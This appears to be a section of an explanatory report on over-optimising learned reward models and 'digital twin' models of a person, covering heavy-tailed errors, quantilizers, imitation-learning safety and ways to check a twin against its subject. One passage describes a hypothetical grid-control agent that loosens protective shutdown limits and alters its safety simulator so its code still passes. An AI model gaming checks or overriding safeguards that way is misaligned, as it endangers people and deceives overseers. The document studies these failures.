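Over-optimisation doesn't always happen. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 replies to each prompt. Declines were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. The paper also tested 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model was given both the question and the answer, the share of correct choices peaked at 64 answers. When it was given only the answer, the share peaked at 4 answers and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256.

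Gui and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy on a set of primary-school mathematics problems as the AI searched more options, while *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same set rose and then fell. The number of options an AI can safely search therefore seems to depend on the reward model, and a limit that worked for one might be wrong for another.

### Heavy-tailed errors

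The frequency of very large errors can matter more than the average size of all errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The distribution of incomes is roughly heavy-tailed, unlike that of heights.

Suppose an offer gets a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are standard normal, the most likely explanation is that each contributed 5. Now suppose the error instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. An error near 10 is then unusual, but a true value of even 5 is far less likely, so the offer's expected value is about 0.4. With a score of 40 it would be about 0.1, so the highest scores are the least informative.

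*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the required score rises without limit, the expected value of an option that reaches it approaches the average of all options, so the search does no better than a random choice. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of the true values and have a heavy tail, in a slightly stricter sense than above, and that the true values have a much thinner tail.

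Developers usually limit over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original chatbot. Kwa and colleagues show that when the scores have a heavy tail, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence stays close to zero, by very occasionally producing something with an enormous score. This result doesn't require independence, but it shows only that such a system exists, and ordinary training might not find it.

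Gui and colleagues work out what happens when true values have a maximum, as they do on a rating scale:

| Model's errors | Value of the chosen option after a very large search |
|---|---|
| Normal, and equally large for all options | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, with a tail that shrinks exponentially | Levels off between the average and the best |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average |
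| Normal, but largest for bad options | Can fall below the average |

The first three rows assume that errors are independent of true values. When errors depend on true values, as in the last row, a search can do harm even without heavy tails. The scores may also look good by ordinary standards. In one simulated failure, they ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They think the decline in the earlier OpenAI experiments came from errors that depended on the true value. No one has run the same test on a digital twin's ratings. A twin that rates offers from 1 to 7 can't make an unlimited error, but it can give a 7 to both excellent and terrible offers. If half the offers rated 7 are excellent and half are terrible, the assistant will choose a terrible one half the time, however many offers it considers.

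Converting choice probabilities into utilities with the Bradley–Terry rule replaces a bounded scale with an unbounded one, so a small error in a probability near 100% can become a large error in utility. If Dana would accept an offer 99% of the time but her twin predicts 99.9999%, the calculated utility difference between accepting and declining is 13.8 instead of 4.6.

### One wrong answer in a thousand

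A model can predict a person very well and still contain an error that a search would find. Suppose Dana would never call a work schedule perfect, but the model of her does so with probability 0.001 whenever the assistant describes one. If the model is otherwise accurate, this error lowers its average log-score by only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. Training therefore does little to remove the error, and a check against a few hundred of Dana's real answers would probably miss it.

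If the assistant asks once about each of 1,000 schedules, the chance of at least one false "perfect" is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000 schedules, it is almost certain. The assistant will then choose at random from the schedules that got the false answer, so its choice won't reflect anything the model has learned about Dana.

This version of the error is easy to correct because it comes from an unlucky draw. The assistant can query the model about the winning schedule again, and the model will output "perfect" twice in a row only once in a million times. The error is harder to correct if it is attached to particular schedules. For example, the model might output "perfect" 99.9% of the time on one schedule in a thousand and be accurate on the rest. On the bad schedule, it gives Dana's real answer a probability of at most 0.001, which is a log loss of at least 6.9 nats. Averaged over a thousand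 schedules, that loss can be as little as 0.007 nats, but querying the model again about the bad schedule will almost always give the same wrong answer.

Gui and colleagues prove that small searches reveal little about such errors. If two models differ only in how they treat the top share δ of options, the expected results of searching N options differ by at most

(best value − worst value) × (1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ).

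When δ is 0.001, this is at most 1% of the range for a search of ten options but up to 63% for a search of a thousand. An assistant could perform well for months on short lists of jobs and then fail the first time it searched a long one.

### Situations nobody has been asked about

These calculations assume a fixed pool of options, but an AI can also invent new ones. Dana's answers show that she dislikes driving, weekend shifts and paperwork, but they don't show how much patients matter to her, because every job in her interview involved patients. An assistant that designed a job to get a high rating from the model of her preferences might propose work from home with no driving, weekends, paperwork or patients. The model could rate this job very highly even if it were accurate about every job that a nurse is normally offered.

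Something similar happens when developers train a chatbot with simulated users, because the users' behaviour determines which situations the chatbot learns to handle. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and tested them with 283 people. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. The assistant trained with it earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. The other simulator was the same language model fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred the resulting assistant 58% of the time.

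Suh and colleagues blame the unrealistic behaviour of the prompted simulator, whose messages were too cooperative and predictable. In separate automated tests, using a larger language model helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the prompted one. Assistants trained with prompted simulators also did much worse when talking to the fine-tuned one, but assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator did not do much worse with prompted ones. Switching simulators is therefore an easy way to check whether an assistant has adapted to the peculiarities of one. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result for another simulator trained on human conversations. Agents trained with that simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when talking to each of nine other simulated users, although the comparison involved no real people.

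*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extremely capable AI that pursues a fixed learned objective and judges plans only by their outcomes. In one example, a software agent runs an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on safety simulations. The agent reduces the outage count by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Random actions would have been fairly harmless, because an agent needs skill to damage a grid seriously.

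Under certain conditions, a safe objective provably must contain a huge amount of information about what its designers want. The amount grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the AI needs in case that outcome is unattainable. If the first number were 100 and the second a billion, the objective would need roughly 100 billion bits, whereas the transcript of a two-hour interview contains about a million.

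The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. That assumption is much too pessimistic for a person model, since Dana's dislike of driving at night applies to thousands of possible jobs, and a language model has learned a great deal about people before it is given her interview. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with equal values. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, but this depends on how many unrelated groups there are, which nobody has measured. Their result therefore gives more reason to distrust a fixed model under extreme optimisation than to expect disaster when an assistant picks from a list of jobs.

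### Would a very accurate imitation share the person's aims?

A more accurate model has fewer errors for a search to find. But *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that even a good imitation might go wrong systematically. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn something like a planner, but probably not exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, and the model learns a planner without that limit. Such a planner might pursue goals the person doesn't have, and do so more effectively than the person could.

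Dana, for example, thinks about two years ahead when she chooses a job, while her model might plan for the rest of her life. Both would turn down a job with a terrible commute. But if the assistant queried the model about saving for old age, the answer might be decades of unpleasant, well-paid work. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is and noted that small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless.

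Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this and five related arguments. They are concerned with human extinction, and mainly argue that no human has ever taken control of the world, so an AI that did so would be a very bad imitation, which training works against. They restate Krueger's argument as the claim that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would". They answer that the model has to explain all its training data, which are full of human limitations. A model that acted like a human in most situations but optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a human. And if a small change would make the model fit people better, training should make that change.

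The strength of this reply depends on the data. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to describe a Dana who looks two years ahead than a Dana with no limit. Suppose also that when the two descriptions disagree about a question, the accurate two-year description gives her usual answer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Each such question then provides an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for the accurate description, so about 17 of them would outweigh its extra complexity. If the descriptions disagree on only one question in a thousand, Dana would have to answer about 17,000 questions. Her own record can't provide enough evidence, but the records of millions of other people who plan only a few years ahead probably can. Cohen and Hutter therefore have the better argument about limits that many people share, though Krueger's concern remains for those particular to Dana.

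Current twins tend to be more rational than people, but most are prompted assistants that developers trained to reason well, so this is weak evidence about systems that learn only to imitate.

The more serious limitation is that Cohen and Hutter's argument rules out only plainly inhuman behaviour. It doesn't rule out a model wrongly predicting that Dana would accept a job, because a human could make the same mistake. The argument also covers only the imitator, whereas the assistant here is a search that uses an imitator. No person has ever compared a million plans and carried out the one they liked best, so the assistant can behave unlike any person even if the model is an excellent copy.

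Cohen and Hutter make a related point in reply to another of the arguments. A model that predicts how people plan must contain something that can plan, but a plan inside a prediction has no effect until something carries it out. An assistant that acts on the plans Dana's model recommends gives them that effect. Cohen and Hutter regard systems that choose actions to maximise a reward as a different and more worrying case.

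### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to search fewer options. In the example with normal errors, rating 10 offers instead of 100 lowers the value of the chosen offer from 1.77 to 1.09, which is a large loss when the errors are harmless. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited amount of optimisation can improve on none even when the objective contains very little information, but their theorem doesn't determine how much optimisation is right in a given case.

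Another way to limit the search is to use a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the top-rated options, such as the top 10%, instead of taking the highest-rated one. If the model wrongly gives a perfect rating to one schedule in a thousand, a random pick from the top 10% will be one of these at most 1% of the time (0.001/0.1 = 0.01). This holds for any number of schedules, whereas an assistant that took the top-rated of 10,000 schedules would almost certainly choose a bad one. However, with the 100 job offers and normally distributed errors, a quantilizer gets an average value of 1.22, compared with 1.77 for taking the top-rated offer.

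Developers of chatbots more often use a KL penalty. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it gave no better true score for a given amount of change in the AI. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning the strength of the selection, and Gui and colleagues use tests on labelled examples to decide how many options to consider. Both approaches need some knowledge of the true values for at least a sample.

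Another option is to distrust unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* tests a method that penalises answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Its results kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew, while those of ordinary best-of-n declined. But the best option may be unfamiliar too. A cautious assistant would reject the job without patients, but it might also reject a new kind of nursing post that Dana would love.

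*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts the amount of caution for each request. The paper finds that when very high ratings are rare, taking the top-rated option works well and caution means passing over good answers. When many options are rated near the top of the scale, choosing between them by small differences in rating mostly selects errors, so caution is better. The method estimates which case applies, and it did better than fixed strategies in the paper's tests. But it makes this estimate from the ratings alone, so it would treat a single wrong rating at the top of an otherwise ordinary list as a rare good answer.

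### Asking the real person

An assistant can also use its model to prepare a shortlist and let Dana decide. Suppose it shows her the ten highest-scoring offers from a set of 100, and she can tell exactly how much each is worth to her. Her favourite will be worth about 2.4 on average, close to the 2.51 of the best offer. She would get 1.77 if the model chose for her, and 1.54 if she chose from ten random offers. Examining the shortlist therefore recovers most of the value she would lose through the model's errors. In practice the gain would be smaller, because she might misjudge a job from its description.

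Asking takes her time, so the assistant needs a rule for when to do it. Suppose offer A appears better than offer B by an amount d, and the assistant's uncertainty about that difference is normal with a standard deviation of s. The expected benefit of learning the truth before choosing is

s · φ(d/s) − d · Φ(−d/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With s at 1, the benefit is 0.20 when A leads by 0.5 and less than 0.01 when it leads by 2. If an interruption costs Dana 0.05, the assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second.

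The rule depends on how accurately the assistant estimates s. For the schedule that Dana's model wrongly rates as perfect 99.9% of the time, the assistant would find a large lead and almost no uncertainty, so it would act without asking. An ensemble of models would reveal the problem only if its members didn't share the error. The assistant therefore also needs reasons to ask that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a decision that is hard to reverse, a rating much higher than usual, or an option unlike anything in Dana's data.

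Her answers can also improve the model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI should keep updating its objective by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and learning from reactions to what it does. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of a similar method for chatbots. If developers collect fresh human ratings of the chatbot's latest replies in k rounds during training, and train a new reward model each time, the final true score rises by βd ln k, where β now comes from their formula for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, and fresh ratings reduce only the harm from unfamiliar replies, not the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model.

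Deferring has drawbacks besides the interruptions. A job offer may expire before Dana replies. If the assistant asks too often, she may start approving its suggestions without reading them, and her approval would provide little protection. If only the assistant understands a plan, Dana can't judge it any better than her copy could.

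## How can the model be checked against the real person?

The assistant needs evidence from Dana herself about how often her model is wrong, so that it can decide when to ask her and when to rely on the model. Developers can compare her answers with the model's in several ways, but a bad model can pass some of these checks much more easily than others.

### Counting matching answers

In the simplest check, developers count how often the model matches the person on questions it hasn't learned from, then divide by how consistently the person gives the same answers when retested. The Stanford twins' early score of 85% came from this kind of check. A score of 100% seems to mean that the model predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

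But take the question about weekend shifts, where Dana approves on 70% of days. If someone asks her on two separate days, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Suppose a person answers yes at random 70% of the time, and a model's score is the rate at which it matches her answers divided by the rate for a perfect copy of her. A perfect copy matches her 58% of the time and scores 100%. A model that always answers yes matches her 70% of the time and scores 0.70/0.58, or 121%.

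In general, if Dana says yes with probability p and the model outputs yes with probability q, they match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p at 0.7, this is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Rewards for similarity have the same flaw in training. (Dana's case is close to the worst possible for a yes-or-no question. For a model that always gives the more common answer, the ratio peaks at about 121% when p is 0.71, and it is 100% when p is 0.5 or 1.)

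Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared digital twins with a baseline that ignores the individual and predicts the average of other people's answers to each question. On the Twin-2K-500 survey, the twins reached 89.0% of people's test-retest accuracy, but the baseline reached 92.6%. The baseline also beat the language model in the other three datasets they examined. The baseline has the advantage of using real answers to the same question, which a value-learning system may lack. Even so, developers have little reason to trust a twin's high accuracy if the average answer predicts better. Of the 52 studies in their review that put simulated answers to use, only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none reported this baseline.

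Ahn and colleagues propose a stricter score. They subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's, and square the correlation between the remainders. By comparing people's answers on two occasions, they estimated that 61.2% of the variation in people's remainders is stable and the rest is noise, so no model could score above 61.2%. The twins scored 5.3%, or about 9% of the possible maximum. An assistant that serves only Dana could likewise subtract the average nurse's answer to each question from both her answer and the model's before comparing them.

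A model that halved every difference between people would still correlate perfectly with them, so Kinzinger and Hartmann also compare the spread of the twins' answers with the spread of people's answers. Another useful control is to swap predictions between participants. When Ahn and colleagues did this, a score of 4.4% in one dataset fell to less than 0.04%, which shows that the twins had picked up some real information about individuals, though not much.

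Each of these scores applies only to the questions used to measure it. The twins' reactions to particular questions accounted for 13.4% of the variation in people's answers on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 others. Even if Dana's model does well on questions about politics, the assistant still has no evidence that the model can choose her shifts.

### Scoring the probabilities

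A better check on a model that gives random answers is to score its probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as the log-probability that developers use in training. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if reporting the true distribution scores better on average than any other report. Another strictly proper rule is the squared error, (q − y)², where y is 1 if Dana says yes and 0 if she says no. Its average is

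p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is the squared model error, so the average is lowest when q equals p.

| Model's probability of yes | Matches, relative to Dana's own consistency | Average squared error (lower is better) | Average log-probability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121% | 0.300 | −∞ |
| 0.70 (perfect copy) | 100% | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.62 | 94% | 0.216 | −0.625 |
| 0.50 | 86% | 0.250 | −0.693 |

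The model that always outputs yes has the best match rate, but it scores worst under both proper scoring rules, below even a coin toss. About 36 of Dana's answers would usually show that it is worse than a perfect copy. Showing the same for the model with a probability of 0.62 would take about 500 answers, because its average squared error is only 0.0064 higher than a perfect copy's. Those answers could be spread over many questions, since the scores can be averaged.

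Proper scoring rules also exist for answers on a scale. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes a strictly proper one that uses cumulative probabilities. For each point on a scale from 1 to 7, the rule compares the model's probability that Dana's rating is at or below that point with whether it actually was.

If developers can only sample the model's answers, they have to allow for sampling noise. With ten draws per question, even a perfect copy would have an average squared error of 0.231 instead of 0.210. They can draw more answers to reduce this extra error, or subtract its expected value.

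Asking Dana twice is more useful here than it was for the match rate. Her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 for the weekend shifts. Half of that, 0.21, is the average squared error of a perfect copy. Developers can therefore estimate the lowest error any model could achieve by halving the rate at which she disagrees with herself, and then compare their model's error with it. If she remembers and repeats her earlier answers, the estimate will be too low and the model will look worse than it is.

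Calibration is a looser requirement. Ought, a research organisation, told participants in an online judgement experiment that someone is well calibrated if things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. To check the calibration of Dana's model, developers need her to answer each question only once. They gather all the questions on which the model gave a probability near 0.7 and see whether she said yes to about 70% of them.

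A model can be calibrated and still contain almost no information about Dana's views. Suppose she would always say yes to seven questions in ten and always say no to the other three. A model that assigns every question a 0.7 probability of a yes is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify the questions she would say no to. Its average squared error is 0.21, the same as that of a perfect model of someone who has a 70% chance of saying yes to each question. Asking Dana the same questions again would reveal the problem, because she would repeat every answer, which shows that a perfect model of her would have an error of zero.

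If a model's average error is as low as possible, its probabilities are right for nearly all questions like those in the test. It could still make rare but serious errors, because these barely change the average. Developers must also be able to sort the answers into categories or place them on a scale, so the method is hard to apply to a paragraph of advice or a conversation.

### Asking a judge to spot the copy

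Developers can test simulated conversations by asking a judge to tell them from real ones. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), a language model reads two conversations with an AI assistant, one by a real user and one by a simulated user, and tries to pick the real one. An accuracy of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. The judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. If it picks the same position both times, the answer it gave with more confidence counts.

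Simulators that do well on simpler measures often fail this test. *MIMESIS* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 out of 5 for matching users' writing style, yet the judge's accuracy was 42 points away from chance, or about 92% correct. The length of the sample also matters. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) runs the test on both single replies and whole sessions with a coding assistant. If the clues in each reply were independent, a judge who is right about 60% of single replies would be right 73% of the time by taking the majority verdict on nine of them.

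The result also depends on who judges. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to build five simulations of a volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers then ranked the volunteer's real replies to 60 prompts against the simulated ones. The acquaintances put the real replies first most often. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, put replies from one simulation first more often than the real ones. A judge who doesn't know Dana can hardly tell whether a reply sounds like her, only whether it sounds like a person.

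Even friends may judge an imitation by its style and personality rather than its values. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted for up to ten minutes with two partners, one of whom was imitating someone they knew, about an imaginary problem such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human, the guesser was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with chance. Players said they relied mostly on word choice, typing habits and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. A model could therefore pass such a test by copying Dana's emojis while getting her priorities wrong.

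Wellyanto and colleagues also built an imitation of one of the paper's authors from an archive of 434,085 messages, an autobiography and a personality test, using the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The author's friends picked him over the imitation in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the imitation may have been indistinguishable from him or quite easy to spot. If friends really could pick him 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing that they did better than chance. Showing that their accuracy was within five points of 50% would take nearly 400 rounds. If friends fail to spot an imitation in a small study, that is therefore weak evidence that the imitation is good.

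The friends' reasons may be more useful than the score. One noticed that the imitation used "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. Another had called the other players incompetent and was suspicious when the imitation didn't respond, because the real person would have objected. For value learning, the missing objection matters much more than the timing of a catchphrase, but a verdict of "real" or "fake" gives them equal weight.

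### Checking the judge

People are too slow to judge thousands of conversations, so most developers use language models, whose judgements also need checking. For example, in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a real conversation and write a short description of the user's task and habits. A simulator then used the description to hold a new conversation, and GPT-5.4 mini rated from 1 to 10 how closely the simulated user's behaviour resembled the real user's. The average rating was 4.95 with the small model's descriptions and 3.90 with descriptions by GPT-5.5.

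To check these ratings, the researchers took 100 real conversations, each with two simulated versions that the judge had rated differently. Without seeing the ratings, they chose the version they thought was more faithful.

| Gap between the judge's two ratings | Pairs | Judge agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41 | 80.5% |
| 2 points | 20 | 85.0% |
| 3 points or more | 39 | 97.4% |

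The judge is therefore reliable when its scores differ widely and less reliable when they are close. Their model's advantage over GPT-5.5 averages about one point, and at that gap the judge disagreed with the human labels on one pair in five. Averaging over 700 conversations removes most of the judge's random error, but it would not remove a consistent bias toward one style of simulation.

The validation left out pairs with equal ratings, which are presumably the hardest to separate. It tested only whether the judge put two simulations in the right order, so it doesn't establish how faithful a simulation with a rating of 5 is. The researchers also did the labelling themselves, with no labels from the users. *TwinVoice* (2025) also lacks labels from the people being simulated. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its judge agreed with expert annotators at 0.65 on a sample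 of 50 items. That is close to the 0.67 at which the annotators agreed with each other, but they could all have been wrong about the person.

A machine judge can match or beat human strangers at identifying a person's real reply. Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 users from each of two datasets, and in most conditions Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as the majority of about six people. They also found that a simulator given only a written summary of the user seemed as human to the judge as one given the user's message history, but was less likely to say what the user had said.

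Mehri and colleagues tried a control that any judge-based test could include. For 147 people who had at least two conversations, they gave the simulator the right task but a description of habits from a different, randomly chosen user. The simulator still received a much higher fidelity rating than one with no description of habits. Using a description from another of the same person's conversations raised the rating only modestly further. Much of a high rating may come from behaving like a real user in general. To find out how much of the rating for Dana's model depends on information specific to her, developers should also test the model with another nurse's data in place of hers.

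### Asking the person to review the answers

Dana knows things about herself that no outside judge does, so developers could show her the model's answers and ask whether they are right. Fell tested this approach with 12 people in the UK, who helped design AI agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. A language model wrote a description of each participant from their survey answers about their values, personality and home. In an hour-long interview, participants corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed a lot, the software revised the description and ran the scenario again. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

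Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. But they hadn't seen how their agents did on the new scenarios, where the results were mixed. Some agents always took the same side as their owner, while one or more almost always disagreed. People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but the agents never did. On a question that asked for a number, people's answers varied widely while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

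Agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which are also the ones where a personal description matters least. They did particularly badly on a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, a subject the interviews hadn't covered. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. The people worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents stressed the benefits to the grid.

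Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The interview continued until most participants had seen their agent succeed, and they never saw where it would fail. People also tend to accept flattering, general statements as specific to them, and to value things they have helped to make. Some participants changed their minds to match the agent. One had argued that energy discounts should depend on the time of day, because this would discourage people from sitting at home watching television. The agent instead raised the difficulties poorer households would face, and the participant decided it had cleverly captured what they wanted to say.

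The study can't show that taking part in the design caused the overtrust, because it had 12 participants and no comparison group who received an agent without helping to design it. Not every disagreement on the new scenarios counts as a failure either, because people have few settled views about energy and might have answered differently on another day. But random changes of mind wouldn't make all the agents more decisive than their owners, or put every agent that disagreed about car charging on the same side. No participant could have noticed these patterns by looking at one agent.

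Review by the person still helps find omissions. Participants told Fell about health conditions that made it dangerous to turn down the heating, and one said she would rather be cold than give up beautiful windows. A statistical test might show that a model is wrong about heating, but not why.

Two precautions would make Dana's approval more informative. She should answer each question before she sees the model's answer, so that it can't influence hers. Developers could also mix in answers from another nurse's model without telling her. If she accepts those as often as her own model's, her approval is weak evidence that the model represents her.

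### Looking for the worst disagreements

All these checks use questions chosen for convenience or at random. But an assistant that searches for highly rated options will tend to find ones the model overrates, so the most demanding check is to search for such options deliberately and ask Dana about them.

Suppose again that Dana would never call a schedule perfect, but her model reliably gives that rating to one schedule in a thousand. Among 10,000 schedules, the model will wrongly rate about ten as perfect. If Dana reviews 100 schedules at random, she has about a 10% chance of seeing any of these errors. If she reviews the ten schedules the model rates highest, nearly all of them will be errors. Developers can therefore run the same search that the assistant will use and show Dana the top-rated schedules before anybody acts on them.

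Another way to choose questions is to look for ones on which two models of the same person disagree. Suppose one model of Dana gives a proposal a 90% chance of her approval and a second, built with a different language model and different data, gives it 20%. At least one of these probabilities must be wrong by 35 points or more. Dana's answer is evidence about which model is more accurate, because a yes is 4.5 times as likely under the first model as under the second, and a no is eight times as likely under the second. If both models gave 90%, her answer would not help to choose between them.

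Fell's car-charging result suggests a third source of questions, subjects the person's data don't cover. If Dana's interview never mentioned night driving, a few questions about it may reveal more than fifty questions about her family would.

If this method finds no serious errors, that is good evidence that a search of the same kind and size won't find any soon. A search through a million schedules could still find an error that a search through 10,000 missed. Rival models can't reveal an error they share. After correcting an error, developers have to search again, because the corrected model will have different top-rated schedules.

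The results also don't show how often the model is wrong overall. If Dana rejects nine of the ten top-rated schedules, the model may still be right about nearly all the others. Developers need a separate random sample to estimate the overall error rate. They should also ask her more than once about the largest disagreements, since some will occur only because she was having an off day. Steiner's worry about hard cases applies here too, because the questions that divide the models may be ones she finds unusually difficult.

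### How many clean answers are enough?

A random sample can only rule out errors that are common enough to appear in it. If a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.001, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

Developers need about 3,000 answers with no bad ones to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. If they find one bad answer, they need about 4,700 answers in total, with no other bad ones.

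Software can check for some errors. If developers already know that Dana never calls a schedule perfect, they can search 3,000 answers for the word "perfect" in seconds. But if only Dana can recognise a bad answer, and she needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes her 25 hours.

Even that many answers may be far too few for an assistant that searches widely. To keep the chance of a bad answer below 5% in a search of 10,000 options, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 200,000. Confirming this would take nearly 600,000 clean answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the ones the assistant will face later, so clean answers about ordinary shifts, however many there are, can't rule out errors about new kinds of schedules.

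### Familiar questions and changed minds

A model can also score too high because it was trained on the test data. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments, with 40 more held out. On their stricter score, it reached 7.57% on the training experiments and 0.73% on the held-out ones. An ordinary model without this training scored 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. Testing only on the training experiments would have suggested that fine-tuning made the score five times as high, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the ordinary one on the held-out experiments.

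New questions are the best protection, but they stop being new if developers keep adjusting Dana's description until the model gets them right. The test then becomes part of the training. Something like this happened with one of Fell's participants, who said in the interview that they opposed a special energy tariff for poorer households. The software added that opposition to the agent's description. When a similar tariff came up in the later survey, the agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral.

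People also change after developers build the model. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages made their simulation's wording more like the volunteer's, but only up to about eight years back. Beyond that, the benefit levelled off and then declined slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had since dropped. The finding comes from one person's writing, so it shows little about how fast values change.

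Ordinary scores can hide such changes. Suppose Dana's model correctly predicts that she approves of turning down weekend shifts on 70% of days. She then has a baby and approves on 90% of days, but the model still gives 70%. It is now 20 percentage points off, yet its average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.13 because her answers have become easier to predict. A perfect model would now have an error of 0.09. To notice the change, developers have to compare the model's probabilities with her recent answers, or estimate the lowest possible error again.

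As a precaution, the assistant can repeat a small set of questions every few months and ask more after a major event in her life. It may find out about the baby from her calendar, but Zhang and Ma found that giving twins information about dates and recent events hardly improved their predictions, so the model may not adjust by itself.

### When there is no real answer to compare with

Some uses of person models, such as Christiano's hypothetical deliberation, depend on predicting answers that nobody will ever give. Developers can only test the model's predictions on similar questions that people do answer.

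One substitute is to predict slow judgements from quick ones. In the slides for *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans defines a slow judgement as one that takes a long time because it involves steps such as extended reasoning, experiments or discussion with experts. He connects the idea to an agent much like Christiano's approval-directed one. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested several algorithms on this kind of prediction. Participants judged whether politicians' statements were true and whether rough numerical claims were right, such as the claim that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report, people gave better answers when they had more time to think and do research.

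Developers could record Dana's view of a job offer after a minute, an hour and a week, then give the model only the first two answers and have it predict the third. If it does this well over many decisions, they have some reason to trust its prediction of her view after a month. That reason gets weaker for longer periods, because the test can't account for anything that happens after the last measurement. For example, Carlsmith's altruist becomes an egoist after reading a novel, and no test done before then would reveal the change.

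Estimating a whale's weight also differs from choosing a job, because researchers can check the estimates against the actual weight and confirm that slower answers are more accurate. If Dana prefers offer A after a minute and offer B after a week, the model can learn to predict the change, but somebody still has to decide whether the later answer should count for more.

Another substitute is to record the model's prediction of how Dana will feel about a job after six months, and compare it with what she says then. To avoid the delay, developers could build a model from her messages up to 2023 and test it on decisions she made in 2025. Both tests cover longer periods than an interview can, and they draw on facts she learned only after choosing. But she can only report on the job she took. She may also have talked herself into liking it, and then the model would get credit for predicting a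 rationalisation.

The model is even harder to check on plans that nobody understands. Developers could test it on someone who will learn to judge a plan later, such as a student nurse who can't yet assess a treatment plan. They would have the model predict what she will think of the plan after her training, then compare the prediction with her actual opinion when she qualifies. They could also test whether explanations written by an AI help the model predict her later opinion or just make it predict approval more often. Success would be encouraging, but the student has teachers who already understand the treatment and can correct her. Nobody could do this for a plan that depends on ideas no human has yet learned.

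## How far can a few real answers correct the model?

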